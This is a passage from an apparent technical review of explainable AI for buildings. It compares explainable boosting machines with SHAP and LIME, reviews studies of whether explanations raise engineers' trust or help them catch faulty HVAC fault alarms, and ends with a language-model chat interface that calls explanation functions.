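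To combine the measures into one score, the researchers rescaled each so that the best method got 1 and the worst got slightly above 0. SHAP came first with 0.930, followed by the EBM with 0.749, LIME with 0.418 and linear regression with 0.220. The rescaling makes the small gap in stability count as much as the 86-percentage-point gap in consistency, so the ranking is much less certain than these scores make it seem.

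### How an explainable boosting machine works

An EBM is a generalised additive model. Its prediction for the Irish homes is

β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₄(x₁₄)

where β₀ is a constant and each f is a curve for one feature. The software learns the curves from many small decision trees:

1. It starts with the average electricity use as the prediction for every home.
2. It fits a small tree to the remaining errors, using only one feature, such as floor area, and adds a small fraction of the tree's output to the prediction.
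3. It does the same with the next feature, and goes through all the features again and again, usually for thousands of rounds.
4. It adds up all the trees for each feature to get that feature's curve. It repeats the process on resampled data and averages the curves.

Because training adjusts one feature at a time in small steps, the model tends to split a shared effect between two correlated features. After training, an engineer can plot the 14 curves and read off what each feature adds to a prediction. This needs no sampling, so repeating the explanation gives the same result.

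A sum of single-feature curves cannot represent interactions such as the one in the cooling formula. If the number of people varies evenly from 0 to 50 and the temperature from 22 to 34 °C, the best additive version is

P = 2.5 + 0.8N + 2.25(T − 22)

For 50 people at 34 °C, the additive model gives 69.5 kW and the original formula gives 77 kW, so the model is 7.5 kW too low when the building needs the most cooling. An EBM can correct this error by adding a term for a pair of features, which a person can read as a heatmap. Haag and colleagues left such terms out to keep the methods comparable.

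### The case for a readable model

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that developers should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. A post-hoc explanation cannot match the black box everywhere without becoming as complicated as the black box, and users cannot easily tell where it is wrong. Rudin also disputes that black boxes are usually more accurate on structured data with meaningful features. The Rashomon effect supports this argument, because when many models are about equally accurate, one of them may well be interpretable.

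In the Irish study, the boosted trees explained 67.0% of the variation in electricity use in the test homes, and the EBM explained 61.3%. For a home of 100 square metres, the average error is about 676 kWh a year for the boosted trees and 737 kWh for the EBM. The difference was statistically significant, but the effect was small.

The comparison probably favours the black box slightly. Haag and colleagues tried six types of black box and chose the one that did best on the test homes, so its score may be partly luck. The EBM was more accurate than three of the six, including the random forest and the neural network, and it might have done better with interactions. If the purpose is to tell households why they use more electricity than similar homes, an extra error of 61 kWh seems acceptable in exchange for an explanation that matches the model exactly.

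For other uses, the readable model may not be accurate enough. A forecaster that misses a few peaks can cost a site more in demand charges than a clear explanation is worth, so the developer should compare how much money each model's errors cost during the hours that matter. Some inputs also don't suit an EBM. If it had a curve for each of 480 readings in a time window, or for each pixel of a heat sensor, the model would still be additive, but nobody could read it. Control is a separate problem, although small decision trees have sometimes matched or beaten black-box controllers.

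The Rashomon effect also applies to EBMs. Retraining one on another year's data could shift importance from the number of adults to the number of appliances, with hardly any change in accuracy. An EBM's curves show exactly how the model makes a prediction, but not what would happen if a household bought a more efficient freezer.

Existing systems can also limit the choice. A chiller's manufacturer may refuse to replace its fault detector or reveal how it works. The building owner can still run a post-hoc method on the detector if it accepts test inputs, or train an EBM on the building's own records and investigate cases where it disagrees with the detector. An EBM trained to imitate the detector would be a surrogate model, and the owner would again have to check how closely it matches the detector.

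## Do explanations make building professionals trust a model?

An accurate explanation achieves little if the engineer who reads it ignores the alarm. Researchers have mostly studied whether explanations build trust by asking people for their opinions, and the results depend on the question. Satisfaction is how much people like an explanation and feel they understand it. Stated trust is whether they say they would rely on the model. Use in practice is whether they act on its alarms or leave its controller running. An engineer can like a chart without believing the diagnosis, or say they trust a controller but switch it off the first time a tenant complains.

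### A faulty air-handling unit in a shopping mall

In the most detailed early case, *Explainability and Transparency of Classifiers for Air-Handling Unit Faults*, seven HVAC engineers rated explanations of a fault classifier. The data came from one air-handling unit in a three-storey shopping mall in Estonia. The building management system recorded the unit's readings every 15 minutes from February 2020 to March 2021, and an HVAC engineer labelled five types of fault: a failed fan pressure sensor, heat recovery that stops working, a leaking heating valve, a sticking cooling valve, and a controller that doesn't signal the cooling valve to open.

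The classifier, built with the boosted-tree program XGBoost, used ten measurements and three quantities calculated from them, such as how much the air warms as it passes the heating coil. It made only 25 errors on the test data. But the researchers randomly assigned 66% of the readings to training and 34% to testing, so about 88% of the test readings would have had an immediate neighbour in time in the training set. The 794 readings labelled as a valve leak add up to about 200 hours of operation and may come from only a few leaks. The score is therefore weak evidence of how the classifier would handle the next leak, and no evidence of how it would do on another unit. The researchers acknowledge that studying a single unit is a limitation, and add that the pandemic put unusual loads on the mall's ventilation during this period.

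When the classifier reports a fault, the software selects the inputs with above-average SHAP values and adds any others that the engineers consider relevant to that type of fault. It then plots their readings over the preceding hours, marks when the fault was present, and prints each input's percentage contribution beside its curve.

In the chart for the valve leak, the heating valve closes at 11:45, but the air passing the coil later warms by about 6 °C, compared with 2.6 °C earlier in the day. This temperature difference contributes 50% to the fault probability, the slow speed of the heat recovery wheel contributes 28%, and the valve position contributes 0%. SHAP identified what the model used, but an engineer also needs to know that the valve was closed to confirm the fault, because warming is only suspicious if no hot water should be flowing. The valve position appears in the chart only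 because the software adds the inputs that engineers ask for.

### What the seven engineers thought

The engineers saw three displays for each of two faults: a standard SHAP chart for one reading, another covering several hours, and the new display with SHAP values beside the readings. They rated, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that each display explained the fault, and gave their satisfaction with the graphics a score out of 10. The table gives the averages.

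| | SHAP, one reading | SHAP, several hours | SHAP beside readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan sensor: explains the fault | 3.00 | 2.71 | 3.71 |
| Valve leak: explains the fault | 3.14 | 2.28 | 4.71 |
| Fan sensor: satisfaction | 5.71 | 6.57 | 9.00 |
| Valve leak: satisfaction | 5.71 | 5.85 | 7.85 |

The new display came first on every measure, but the engineers were split over the fan sensor. The display's average score there was 3.71 and its median was 5, which is possible with seven people only if four gave the top mark and the other three averaged 2. The same display scored 9 out of 10 for satisfaction, so at least some of the engineers liked a chart that did not convince them. They largely agreed about the valve leak. The second display had a median of 1 there, so at least four of the seven strongly disagreed that it explained the leak.

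The researchers conclude that the new display increased the engineers' confidence in the diagnosis. But they measured something closer to satisfaction, since they asked the engineers whether a chart explained a given fault, not whether they would send a technician.

The ratings also can't show that SHAP made the difference, because only the new display plotted the readings over time, and nobody saw those curves without the SHAP values. Engineers have long used trend charts to find faults, so the curves alone might have scored just as well. The researchers had earlier asked the same engineers what an explanation should contain. From the answers, they classed limiting the display to relevant variables as critical, showing a short history as important, and showing each input's contribution to the fault as optional. SHAP may still have helped by determining which curves were plotted.

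The study's lead author, Meas, includes the questionnaire in the master's thesis behind it, *XAI-Based Fault Detection, Diagnosis and Monitoring Method for Air Handling Units* (2022), and there are other reasons for caution there. The new display always came last, after two charts that many engineers find hard to read, and the people rating it had helped to set its requirements. Every alarm had a fault probability of at least 97%, so the engineers never had to judge a doubtful one. Even below the charts for the valve leak, the printed question is whether the plot explains a "fan pressure sensor malfunction". This is probably a copying error that the engineers ignored, but it makes those ratings less certain. Meas recommends repeating the survey with more people.

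### Two objections from the engineers

One engineer objected to the weights in the fan chart. The fault was in the pressure sensor, but fan speed had a weight of 68% and pressure only 13%. The control system uses the pressure reading to set the fan speed, so a failed sensor also changes the speed. Here, the speed fell from 75% to 30% as the pressure reading fell from 44.5 to 3.6 pascals. Either drop would have been enough to recognise the fault.

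The weights can be arbitrary, judging by an earlier model from the same team. Belikov and colleagues explained a fault of the same type with a classifier that also received the speed of the return fan, which draws air back out of the rooms. The SHAP values were 8.35 for the return fan's speed, 3.97 for the pressure and 0.04 for the supply fan's speed. Both fans had slowed from 75% to 30%, so the model could use either. The later classifier did not receive the return fan's speed, which probably explains why the supply fan had the most weight there and almost none in the earlier model.

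The engineer's objection may therefore be to the model rather than the explanation. If the classifier relies mainly on fan speed, it might report a broken sensor whenever the fan slows down for an ordinary reason, such as a timetable. A developer could check by giving it a low fan speed with a normal pressure reading. If it reported a broken sensor, the objection would have been more useful than a high rating because it led the developer to a fault in the model.

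Another engineer found the explanation of the valve leak sufficient but still wasn't sure that the valve was leaking. If the two temperature sensors were not directly before and after the coil, the air might have gained heat in the long ducts between them. SHAP can't distinguish the two causes, because both would give the classifier the same readings and therefore produce the same attributions. A technician would have to check where the sensors are, or shut off the hot water to the coil and see whether the temperature difference remained.

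### What facility managers say they want

Sensor placement is one reason people who run buildings may want more than one answer. Degen, Budnik and colleagues (2021), in *How to Explain It to Facility Managers?*, interviewed four facility managers about software that reports incidents such as a malfunctioning air conditioner. All four expected something different from a learned model than from fixed rules. They wanted several options for each incident, a confidence level for each, and details in terms of the building and its equipment.

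The managers could then compare the options with their own experience. According to *How to Explain It to Facility Managers?*, trust grows when a high-confidence option turns out to be right, and when the option is wrong, the manager's feedback can help the model learn. On this account, trust depends on a record of correct diagnoses, which a single chart cannot provide. The study is based on four interviews, so it can suggest what to build but not how common these wishes are. It also recorded what the managers expected, not how they used a system over time.

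Listing several possible causes helps only if the list includes the right one. The mall's classifier could rank its five fault types by probability, but a badly placed sensor is not one of them. A developer could add an "unknown cause" option or list common causes that the model was not trained to recognise.

Confidence levels can also mislead. One of the seven HVAC engineers said that a fault probability of 1.00 was more convincing than 0.97. But the researchers had removed many normal readings from the training data so that faults were no longer rare, which tends to raise predicted fault probabilities. The full data contain about 26 normal readings for every valve-leak reading. If the classifier had trained on equal numbers of each, a displayed probability of 97.5% would correspond to about 60% at the full data's proportions. Developers can correct for this and should do so before displaying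 the probabilities.

The explanation people need also depends on their work. Energy engineers, who maintain buildings and their equipment, need different explanations at different steps of the same job. Data scientists have other needs. For *How to explain it to data scientists?*, Degen, Min and Nagaraja (2025) interviewed 12 data scientists at Siemens, whose questions included how the raw data had been processed and why one model ranked above another. Those details would be of little use to a facility manager trying to fix a hot meeting room.

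### Chillers in Singapore

The full title of *Explainable AI for Chiller Fault-Detection Systems* ends with "Gaining Human Trust". Belikov and colleagues report faster fault detection and better maintenance planning from this case, which involved a single building. These results are closer to practice than a rating is, because they concern the work itself.

The time savings that Belikov and colleagues report are weak evidence about trust. The researchers don't say how much time the explanations saved or what the comparison was. An engineer may also work faster because the explanation names a sensor to check, whether or not they trust the model. That would be a good reason to provide explanations, but it isn't the one in the title.

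### A survey on home retrofits

Most participants in the largest of these studies were not building professionals. Leuthe, Mirlach and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging explainable AI for informed building retrofit decisions*, trained models to predict the yearly energy use of German houses from features such as insulation, year of construction and heating fuel. Homeowners could use such predictions to decide whether to insulate a wall or replace a boiler.

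Three of the models were meant to be readable: a linear regression, a decision tree and QLattice, which searches for a short mathematical formula. The fourth was a neural network, which the researchers explained with SHAP, LIME, partial dependence plots and accumulated local effects. Accumulated local effects resemble partial dependence plots but change an input only slightly from its value in real cases, which avoids many impossible input combinations.

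The researchers showed each of 137 people all seven explanations in random order. For each explanation, respondents answered four questions on a scale from 1 to 7. Two were about satisfaction, including whether they understood how the model worked. The other two were about stated trust, covering whether they could trust the predictions and whether they would feel confident about a retrofit recommendation that the explanation supported.

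| Explanation | Satisfaction | Stated trust |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 5.65 | 4.77 |
| Linear regression | 5.42 | 4.72 |
| Partial dependence | 5.10 | 4.92 |
| SHAP | 4.92 | 4.74 |
| LIME | 4.78 | 4.57 |
| Accumulated local effects | 4.61 | 4.49 |
| QLattice formula | 4.33 | 4.22 |

The tree scored highest on satisfaction, but partial dependence plots scored highest on trust. Leuthe and colleagues suggest that people understood the tree and the regression well but may have thought them too simple. Trust also varied less than satisfaction, with a range of 0.70 points compared with 1.32. Without QLattice, the range for trust is only 0.43. Measuring only satisfaction would have exaggerated how much the choice of explanation matters.

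The researchers emphasise that choosing the right post-hoc method increases explainability by 10%. That figure compares average scores over all four questions, which were 5.01 for partial dependence and 4.55 for accumulated local effects, a difference of less than half a point. Respondents preferred partial dependence, although it is more likely to mislead when inputs are correlated. The researchers note that respondents had no way of knowing this, since the survey did not explain the methods' technical limits.

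They also conclude that post-hoc methods make the neural network about as explainable as the readable models. But nobody rated the network without an explanation, so the survey can't show whether the explanations increased trust. The network with SHAP earned no more trust than a plain decision tree, scoring 4.74 against the tree's 4.77. The network's typical error was about 4% lower, so a developer who chose the tree would lose little accuracy.

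The average respondent was 30 years old, and 77% had basic or no knowledge of energy in buildings. The 31 people who claimed advanced or expert knowledge are the closest the survey comes to building professionals. Their average scores across all four questions were 5.54 for the tree, 5.23 for partial dependence, 4.70 for SHAP and 4.52 for LIME. This only hints that professionals also prefer a model they can read, because the group was small and assessed its own expertise. No one in the survey made a retrofit decision or found out that a prediction was wrong.

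### Do operators switch off what they do not trust?

Zech and colleagues warn that operators disable systems they do not trust. They conclude that explainability is a prerequisite for adoption, since a disabled system provides no benefit, however well it performed in tests. For example, a controller that saves 20% of a building's energy when running saves only 5% if it runs a quarter of the time, half as much as a controller that saves 10% and is never turned off.

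The argument's weak point is the claim that explanations lead to continued use. The mall engineers, facility managers and survey respondents gave opinions, but nobody recorded whether they kept using a system. Explanations would be a prerequisite for continued use only if operators also rejected systems that worked well but offered no explanations.

When operators switch systems off, it is often because of discomfort, which an explanation would not prevent. Zech and colleagues report that flickering lights and temperature swings lead to complaints, and that operators often disable the system because their trust does not recover even after the problem is fixed.

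Henze and colleagues give a similar account, based on a 2023 workshop on advanced HVAC control. A few complaints from occupants or one frustrated operator can end a project, however much it saves. Operators have also heard promises to "optimise" their buildings before. Vince Cushing, whose company QCoefficient controls the HVAC in several skyscrapers, said that vendors who failed to deliver had "poisoned the well" for later ones. Henze and colleagues suggest that companies avoid inflated terms such as "optimization" and "artificial intelligence".

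Money is another obstacle. Henze and colleagues expect advanced control to cut costs and emissions by 15–25%, yet Siemens ended its work on predictive control for commercial buildings around 2016, and Johnson Controls dissolved its team around 2019. Henze and colleagues believe few companies have adopted the technology because nobody has clearly shown that it pays, or because it doesn't pay yet.

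To judge whether a new controller saves enough money to justify its price, an owner has to separate its savings from those of simple repairs. Suppose a building uses 100 MWh a month. Technicians free a stuck damper and replace clogged filters, which cuts consumption to 88 MWh, and a new controller then cuts it to 80. The vendor can advertise savings of 20%, but the controller saved only 8 of the 20 MWh. Henze and colleagues recommend making the repairs first and having a neutral third party measure the savings. An owner who later discovers that most of the savings came from repairs will have good reason to distrust the vendor, even if the vendor provides a chart of SHAP values to explain the model.

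Working relationships with operators matter even before a model has made any decisions to explain. David Blum's team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which cut the energy use of an office building's rooftop units by about 40%, needed the operators' trust to get access to secure systems and change the control logic. The team also installed software that checked every setpoint before sending it to the equipment. Operators who know that a controller can't exceed safe limits may feel less need to understand each decision. Zech and colleagues also ask for manual overrides and clearly communicated limits, along with explanations.

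Controllers based on physics have been adopted slowly too, although they should have spread faster than learned ones if opacity were the main obstacle. Several of the controllers at the workshop use physical models. Blum's team, for instance, represented each zone of the building as a simple circuit of heat flows and heat stores. The slow adoption of physics-based controllers is only moderate evidence against the adoption argument, because an operator may find it just as hard to see why the optimiser chose a particular setpoint.

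Later events in Blum's building fit the adoption argument better. The laboratory's facilities engineers programmed schedules that imitate the predictive controller by adjusting the supply air temperature to the weather outside. The schedules achieved much of the savings with far less complexity. The engineers chose rules they could read and edit, although they may have wanted easier maintenance more than an explanation.

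Neither Zech and colleagues nor Henze and colleagues measured why operators disable systems. The workshop's participants came from companies, universities, laboratories and government, so their account of building operators is largely second-hand. People who develop controllers may also prefer to blame costs and earlier vendors.

Testing the effect of explanations directly would be easier than testing a controller. Zech and colleagues' objection to A/B tests of controllers does not apply, because an explanation on the operator's screen does not change the temperature of a room. A company that runs the same controller in 40 buildings could show explanations in 20 of them, chosen at random. Over a year, it could record how many hours each controller stayed on, how often operators overrode it and how often occupants complained. Random assignment would tend to even out differences in comfort,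 savings and working relationships between the two groups, although with 40 buildings only a large effect would be clear.

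## Do explanations help people catch and correct a model's errors?

Operators who never switch a controller off can still get poor results if they don't correct its errors. Appropriate reliance means accepting a model's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) distinguish appropriate reliance from trust, which is an attitude towards a system, and from reliance, which is how often people follow the system's advice. Experiments in fields other than building operation suggest that adding an explanation to a prediction improves people's decisions only slightly.

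### Scoring 100 alarms

Suppose a fault detector raises 100 alarms, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. Three operators respond to them differently:

| Operator | Right alarms accepted | Wrong alarms rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every alarm | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80 |
| Chooses carefully | 76 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 86 |
| Accepts 86 alarms at random | about 69 of 80 | about 3 of 20 | about 72 |

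The careful operator and the random one both accept 86 alarms, and they might answer a trust questionnaire the same way. If an explanation led both to accept all 100, their trust would appear to rise equally, but the careful operator's score would fall from 86 to 80, while the random operator's would rise from 72 to 80.

Counting correct decisions gives missed faults and wasted technician visits equal weight. Compared with an operator who accepts every alarm, the careful operator avoids 10 wasted visits but misses 4 real faults. Accepting every alarm is cheaper if a missed fault costs more than 2.5 times as much as a wasted visit.

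Many experiments ask for a decision both before and after people see the model's output. Suppose the careful operator first looks at the sensor readings alone and suspects a fault in 50 of the 80 cases where the alarm is right and 4 of the 20 where it is wrong. After seeing the alarms, the operator changes their mind in 26 of the other 30 cases where the alarm is right and keeps their first judgment in 10 of the other 16 where it is wrong. Relative AI reliance is the share of mistaken first judgments that the person corrects after good advice, here 26 out of 30, or 87%. Relative self-reliance is the share of correct first judgments that the person keeps despite bad advice, here 10 out of 16, or 63%. Both measures leave out the remaining 54 cases because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, reliance cannot be inferred when the person and the model agree from the start.

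These scores also leave out the faults the model misses. In those cases, an operator who relies on alarms gets no explanation to question.

### Building studies have not planted errors

To measure error detection, researchers have to show people some wrong predictions and record how many they reject. A single query of the preprint archive arXiv found no building study that did this, but it could easily have missed one, especially in an engineering journal. Neither the engineers in the Estonian mall study nor the participants in the smart-home study by Das and colleagues had to spot a wrong prediction.

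Such an experiment could use existing recordings of deliberate faults in test facilities, where the correct diagnoses are known, instead of a working building. Engineers could judge each case from the readings, then see the model's diagnosis, and then its explanation. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) uses a similar design to separate the effect of a prediction from that of its explanation. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), on intrusion-detection software for drones, also logs operators' decisions before and after they use the interface.

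An experiment with building engineers could be fairly small. With 20 engineers in each group and 10 wrong diagnoses per engineer, researchers would probably detect a rise from 50% to 65% in the share of wrong diagnoses rejected. They would need more engineers if some are much more sceptical than others, because decisions by the same engineer are not independent.

### Earlier experiments in other fields

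Explanations can improve understanding without increasing trust. The Dutch retailer Ahold Delhaize was interested in more complex models for forecasting store sales, but about 4% of one boosted-tree model's forecasts had large errors. *Why Does My Model Fail?* (Lucic, Haned and de Rijke, 2020) explained these errors by showing the five most important inputs and the range of values for each that would have led to a reasonable forecast. In one example, a store's advertising costs were 18,161, above the range of 8,290 to 15,322.

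The researchers recruited 75 people from the company and the University of Amsterdam. The 44 who saw explanations could tell 84% of the time whether a forecast had a large error. They also agreed more strongly than the 31 people in the control group that they understood why the model made large errors. The two groups did not differ significantly in their trust in the model or willingness to support its use.

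The 84% is weak evidence that the explanations would help analysts catch errors. Each person answered only two such questions, and the control group answered none. The software also needs the actual sales to calculate the ranges, so an analyst could not use the ranges until the error was visible. Unusual inputs alone would be a poor warning sign. All five inputs were outside their ranges for 48% of the large errors and 24% of the reasonable forecasts. Since large errors are rare, only about 8% of forecasts with five unusual inputs would have a large error.

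In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) tested whether a bad explanation makes people more cautious. They asked 1,058 people on Mechanical Turk to guess ages from photographs of faces. Some participants also saw a neural network's estimate, with or without a map of the pixels that had supposedly influenced it. The map came from the network itself, from a flawed network whose training photographs had backgrounds that gave away the age, or from a program that highlighted random areas near the edge of the photograph.

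| What participants saw with the photograph | Average error (years) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0 |
| Estimate | 8.4 |
| Estimate and the network's own map | 8.0 |
| Estimate and the flawed network's map | 8.5 |
| Estimate and a random map | 8.7 |

None of the maps significantly changed people's accuracy or how closely they followed the estimate, compared with showing the estimate alone. Participants rated the random maps 4.71 out of 7 for being clear and reasonable, and the genuine ones 5.37. Some noticed the problem, and one described a flawed map as "totally out of whack, like on the wall". The researchers designed the experiment to detect differences of one year, so it could have missed smaller effects.

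The estimates could also make people less accurate in cases where the network did badly and they would have done well on their own, and the network's own maps did not prevent this. But the bad maps always accompanied estimates from the good network, so ignoring them did participants no harm. An operator who ignores an odd map from a ceiling heat sensor could miss a real fault in the model.

Expertise affects which explanations people believe. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) asked 22 computer science students and 22 doctors whether they would recommend image classifiers. Two of the classification tasks involved butterflies, and the third was to distinguish two lung conditions on chest X-rays. Each explanation highlighted part of the image and included a score for how faithfully it described the classifier. The researchers invented the highlights and the scores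 so they could pair a high or low score with either a sensible or an irrelevant area.

People who knew the subject trusted a classifier more when the highlighted area matched their knowledge. Those who didn't know it tended to base their trust on the faithfulness score, although not all the results for this group were statistically significant. The researchers found the same pattern when they taught the students to tell male from female butterflies, making them the experts.

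The experts' behaviour, which Han and colleagues describe as a bias, is sometimes reasonable. If a faithful explanation shows that a classifier relies on the background, an expert is right to reject the classifier. Experts make a mistake when they trust a classifier because of a sensible explanation that does not describe it. An HVAC engineer could make the same mistake if LIME attributed a valve-fault prediction to the valve's temperature readings when the model had used the time of day. The engineer would probably not have a faithfulness score to check the explanation.

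### What newer reviews and experiments add

The most useful estimate of the average effect comes from a meta-analysis. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined results from 33 experiments in which people chose between predefined answers. The effects are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's scores vary:

| Predictions with explanations, compared with | Participants | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
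|---|---|---|---|
| No support | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Predictions alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

Most of the benefit therefore comes from the prediction. If operators' scores on the 100 alarms had a standard deviation of 10, an effect of 0.09 would mean about one more correct decision. Even this may be too high, because the effect was 0.28 in experiments with a high risk of bias but only 0.05 in those with a low risk, and the smaller effect was not statistically significant. The type of explanation, such as feature attributions or counterfactuals, made no significant difference.

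A small average effect could hide larger effects that cancel out. If an explanation leads an operator to accept five more correct alarms and five more false ones, the number of correct decisions stays the same, but the operator catches five fewer errors. Haag's measure is the share of all decisions that were correct, so it cannot show whether people became better at spotting the model's mistakes.

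Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies that did measure appropriate reliance. They list feature-based explanations, which include SHAP, as having no effect on it. Methods that make people think harder, such as asking for their own judgment before showing the model's or offering a second opinion, had a positive effect. Each of these conclusions rests on only a few studies, and 20 of the 22 studies used novices. An experienced engineer might spot more errors or be too easily convinced by an explanation that fits what they already believe.

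*Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes an experiment closer to fault detection. Thirty-two people looked at product images and the outputs of three systems that detect defects. For each image, they judged whether the prediction was correct and whether the explanation was helpful. The researchers counted an explanation as misleading if a participant found it at least partly helpful but misjudged whether the prediction was correct. This happened in 3.1% of responses for the researchers' own system, and in 11.7% and 18.4% for the other two. Participants rated one other system's explanations as slightly more helpful than those of the researchers' system, but those explanations misled them much more often.

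This result is a good reason not to rely on ratings of helpfulness. It is weaker evidence about which explanations are safest, because the three systems also made different predictions, and people have more chances to be misled by a system that is wrong more often. Nobody judged the predictions without explanations, so the experiment cannot show how many of the mistakes were caused by the explanations.

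### The same explanation for a right and a wrong prediction

An explanation can help people catch an error only if it looks different when the model is wrong. Nanduri and colleagues compared LIME's explanations for a correct and an incorrect prediction by a neural network that estimates a building's energy use. In both cases, the most important inputs were whether the building was residential, whether it was commercial, and its floor area, so an engineer could not have used the ranking to decide which prediction to reject.

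The SHAP charts for the two buildings differed. In the correct case, the residential input raised the prediction and the commercial input lowered it, while in the incorrect case the effects were reversed. But the difference may only mean that one building was residential and the other commercial. A correct prediction for another commercial building might have had a very similar chart.

Two buildings are too few to support a general conclusion, but Lucic and colleagues found the same problem in a test set of more than 12,000 sales forecasts. Advertising costs took up about 19% of the places in LIME's lists of the five most important inputs, both for forecasts with large errors and for reasonable ones. The other inputs also appeared about as often in one group as in the other. When the researchers tried LIME's explanations in their experiment, test users could not make sense of the questions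 about errors.

LIME can be faithful to a model and still give similar explanations for right and wrong estimates. Suppose two office buildings have the same age, floor area and number of floors, but one has a server room in the basement. If the model has no input for servers, it will give both buildings the same estimate, and any deterministic method with the same settings will give them the same explanation. The estimate may be right for one building and far too low for the other. An engineer can catch the error only by knowing about the servers, and the explanation can help by showing that the model did not take them into account.

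Explanations are more useful when an error comes from a bad reading or a bad rule. If an explanation shows that an occupancy estimate depends mainly on one carbon dioxide sensor, an operator who knows that a technician has just unplugged that sensor has a good reason to reject the estimate. Experiments should include several kinds of error, because an explanation that helps people notice a broken sensor may be useless when an important input is missing.

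### How developers use explanations to correct models

Developers have more ways to act on an explanation than operators do, since they can remove an input, repair the data or retrain the model. Henkel and colleagues used SHAP values to decide which inputs to drop from their heating models. Researchers testing TreeC on household batteries read the tree, found a bad charging rule and replaced it. In both cases, the people who made the correction had also built the system and could test whether the change worked.

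Clement, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond explaining*, automated part of this process for models that predict energy use. They had hourly data from 36 buildings, and used the years 2019 to 2021 for training and the first five months of 2022 for testing. Energy use had changed after the pandemic, so a model that fitted the earlier years too closely could do badly. Their method has four steps:

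1. The software trains a boosted-tree model and calculates SHAP values for the training cases.
2. It groups cases with similar SHAP values into clusters. A score measures how compact and well separated the clusters are.
3. It retrains the model with shallower trees and calculates the clusters again.
4. If the clusters have improved enough, it keeps the new model and makes further splits in the trees harder. Otherwise, it tries even shallower trees, and it stops after three failed attempts in a row.

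In the four buildings for which the researchers report results, the typical test error was 2–3% lower than with ordinary automated tuning. In one of them, the simpler model explained much less of the variation in the training data (75%, down from 95%) but slightly more in the test data (51%, up from 49%).

These gains may not be typical, because Clement and colleagues chose the four buildings as examples of improvement. The SHAP clusters also may not have been necessary. A developer could instead choose the tree depth by testing different depths on the last few months of the training period, but the researchers did not compare their method with this simpler one.

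In this procedure, no person reads an explanation or corrects an error. The closest example of human correction came from a fifth building, where all the cases fell into one cluster and changing the model's settings made no difference. The researchers then examined the data and found many missing or incorrect entries, probably from a faulty smart meter. The single cluster was a useful clue, although a routine check for gaps and impossible values might have found the problem sooner.

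### What an override reveals

A developer could treat operators' overrides, such as raising a setpoint that the model has lowered, as labels for wrong decisions and train the next version of the model to avoid those decisions. These labels would be unreliable, because people override systems for many reasons and do not override every mistake.

The same override can have several meanings, according to *Heating in human-HVAC interaction for smart homes* (Korus-Du, Stevens and colleagues, 2026), a review of 541 studies. It may correct a prediction error, or it may express a wish for control, a compromise between household members, care for someone vulnerable, or worry about cost. Suppose a resident raises the temperature from 20 to 22 °C for a week because a grandparent is visiting. A model that treats this as a correction may keep heating the home to 22 °C after the visitor has left.

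A lack of overrides is equally hard to interpret. Cold residents may put on a jumper instead, not know how to change the setting, or be unable to afford a warmer room. Repeated overrides can also mislead because buildings warm slowly. Someone who turns up the heating may feel no difference for an hour and turn it up again, even if the first new setpoint was high enough.

The review covers homes, but operators of larger buildings may also override a controller for various reasons, such as when a tenant has complained, a technician needs a fan switched off, or a manager wants to avoid a peak charge. The log also can't show whether the override was necessary. If an operator starts the heating at six instead of seven and the offices are warm by nine, starting at seven might also have warmed them in time.

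Of the 100 alarms, the careful operator rejects 14, of which 10 are wrong and 4 are right. The operator accepts the other 10 wrong alarms, so they don't appear in the override log. A developer who used the operator's decisions as labels would therefore mislabel 14 cases (the 4 right alarms that were rejected and the 10 wrong ones that were accepted), and the next model would learn to repeat some of the operator's mistakes.

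Operators could make the log more useful by choosing a reason for each override from a short list, such as "sensor fault", "complaint" or "maintenance". Developers could then compare the reasons with later inspections before using any of the cases for training. They should also inspect a random sample of the alarms that operators accepted, because the override log doesn't show which of those were wrong. In the example, a sample of 20 from the 86 accepted alarms would contain about two wrong ones on average.

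## What changes when a language model writes the explanation?

A language model can put an explanation into plain words and answer questions about it. It can also write a fluent sentence that has no basis in what the building's model computed. How easily anyone can catch such a sentence depends on the language model's job:

| What the language model does | What a reader can check the text against |
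|---|---|
| Chooses an explanation tool and reports its output | The function it called, the values it passed on and the result |
| Turns attribution values into prose | The size and sign of each attribution, and knowledge of the building for any cause the text adds |
| Sets the temperatures and gives its own reasons | The readings it cites, and how its settings change when someone alters those readings |

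### From a question to a function call

The chat interface in *Explainability Assistant* answers questions about a model that forecasts an office building's hourly electricity use. The model has three main inputs: indoor temperature, outdoor temperature and earlier consumption. Suppose a facility manager has just looked at case 38 and asks what the prediction is and how to change it. The system handles the question as follows:

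1. The software sends the language model the question, the conversation so far and descriptions of 20 available functions.
2. The language model replies in a fixed format that lists the functions to run. Here it picks one that makes the prediction for case 38 and one that searches for counterfactuals. It must also describe in words what it is about to do.
3. The software runs the functions on its own server, using the forecasting model and programs such as SHAP.
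4. The results appear in the chat.

The question does not include the number 38, so the language model has to take it from the conversation. The forecast and the attributions come from the same programs that a dashboard would use, not from the language model.

The researchers tested step 2 on 180 questions. They wrote 20 themselves and had two larger language models generate the other 160, which they checked and corrected. They arranged the questions in two sets of 100, each containing the 20 handwritten ones. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the expected function calls exactly.

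| Language model | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 88% | 91% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 74% |
| GPT-5-mini | 74% | 79% |

The researchers compare the best result with the 76.8% reported for TalkToModel, an earlier chat system that relied on a custom grammar, and credit the improvement to both function calling and better language models. Two of the four models in the table did no better than TalkToModel despite using function calling, which suggests that the language model matters a great deal. The comparison is loose because the two systems answered different test questions. All four models are now well behind the best available, so errors at this step are probably rarer today.

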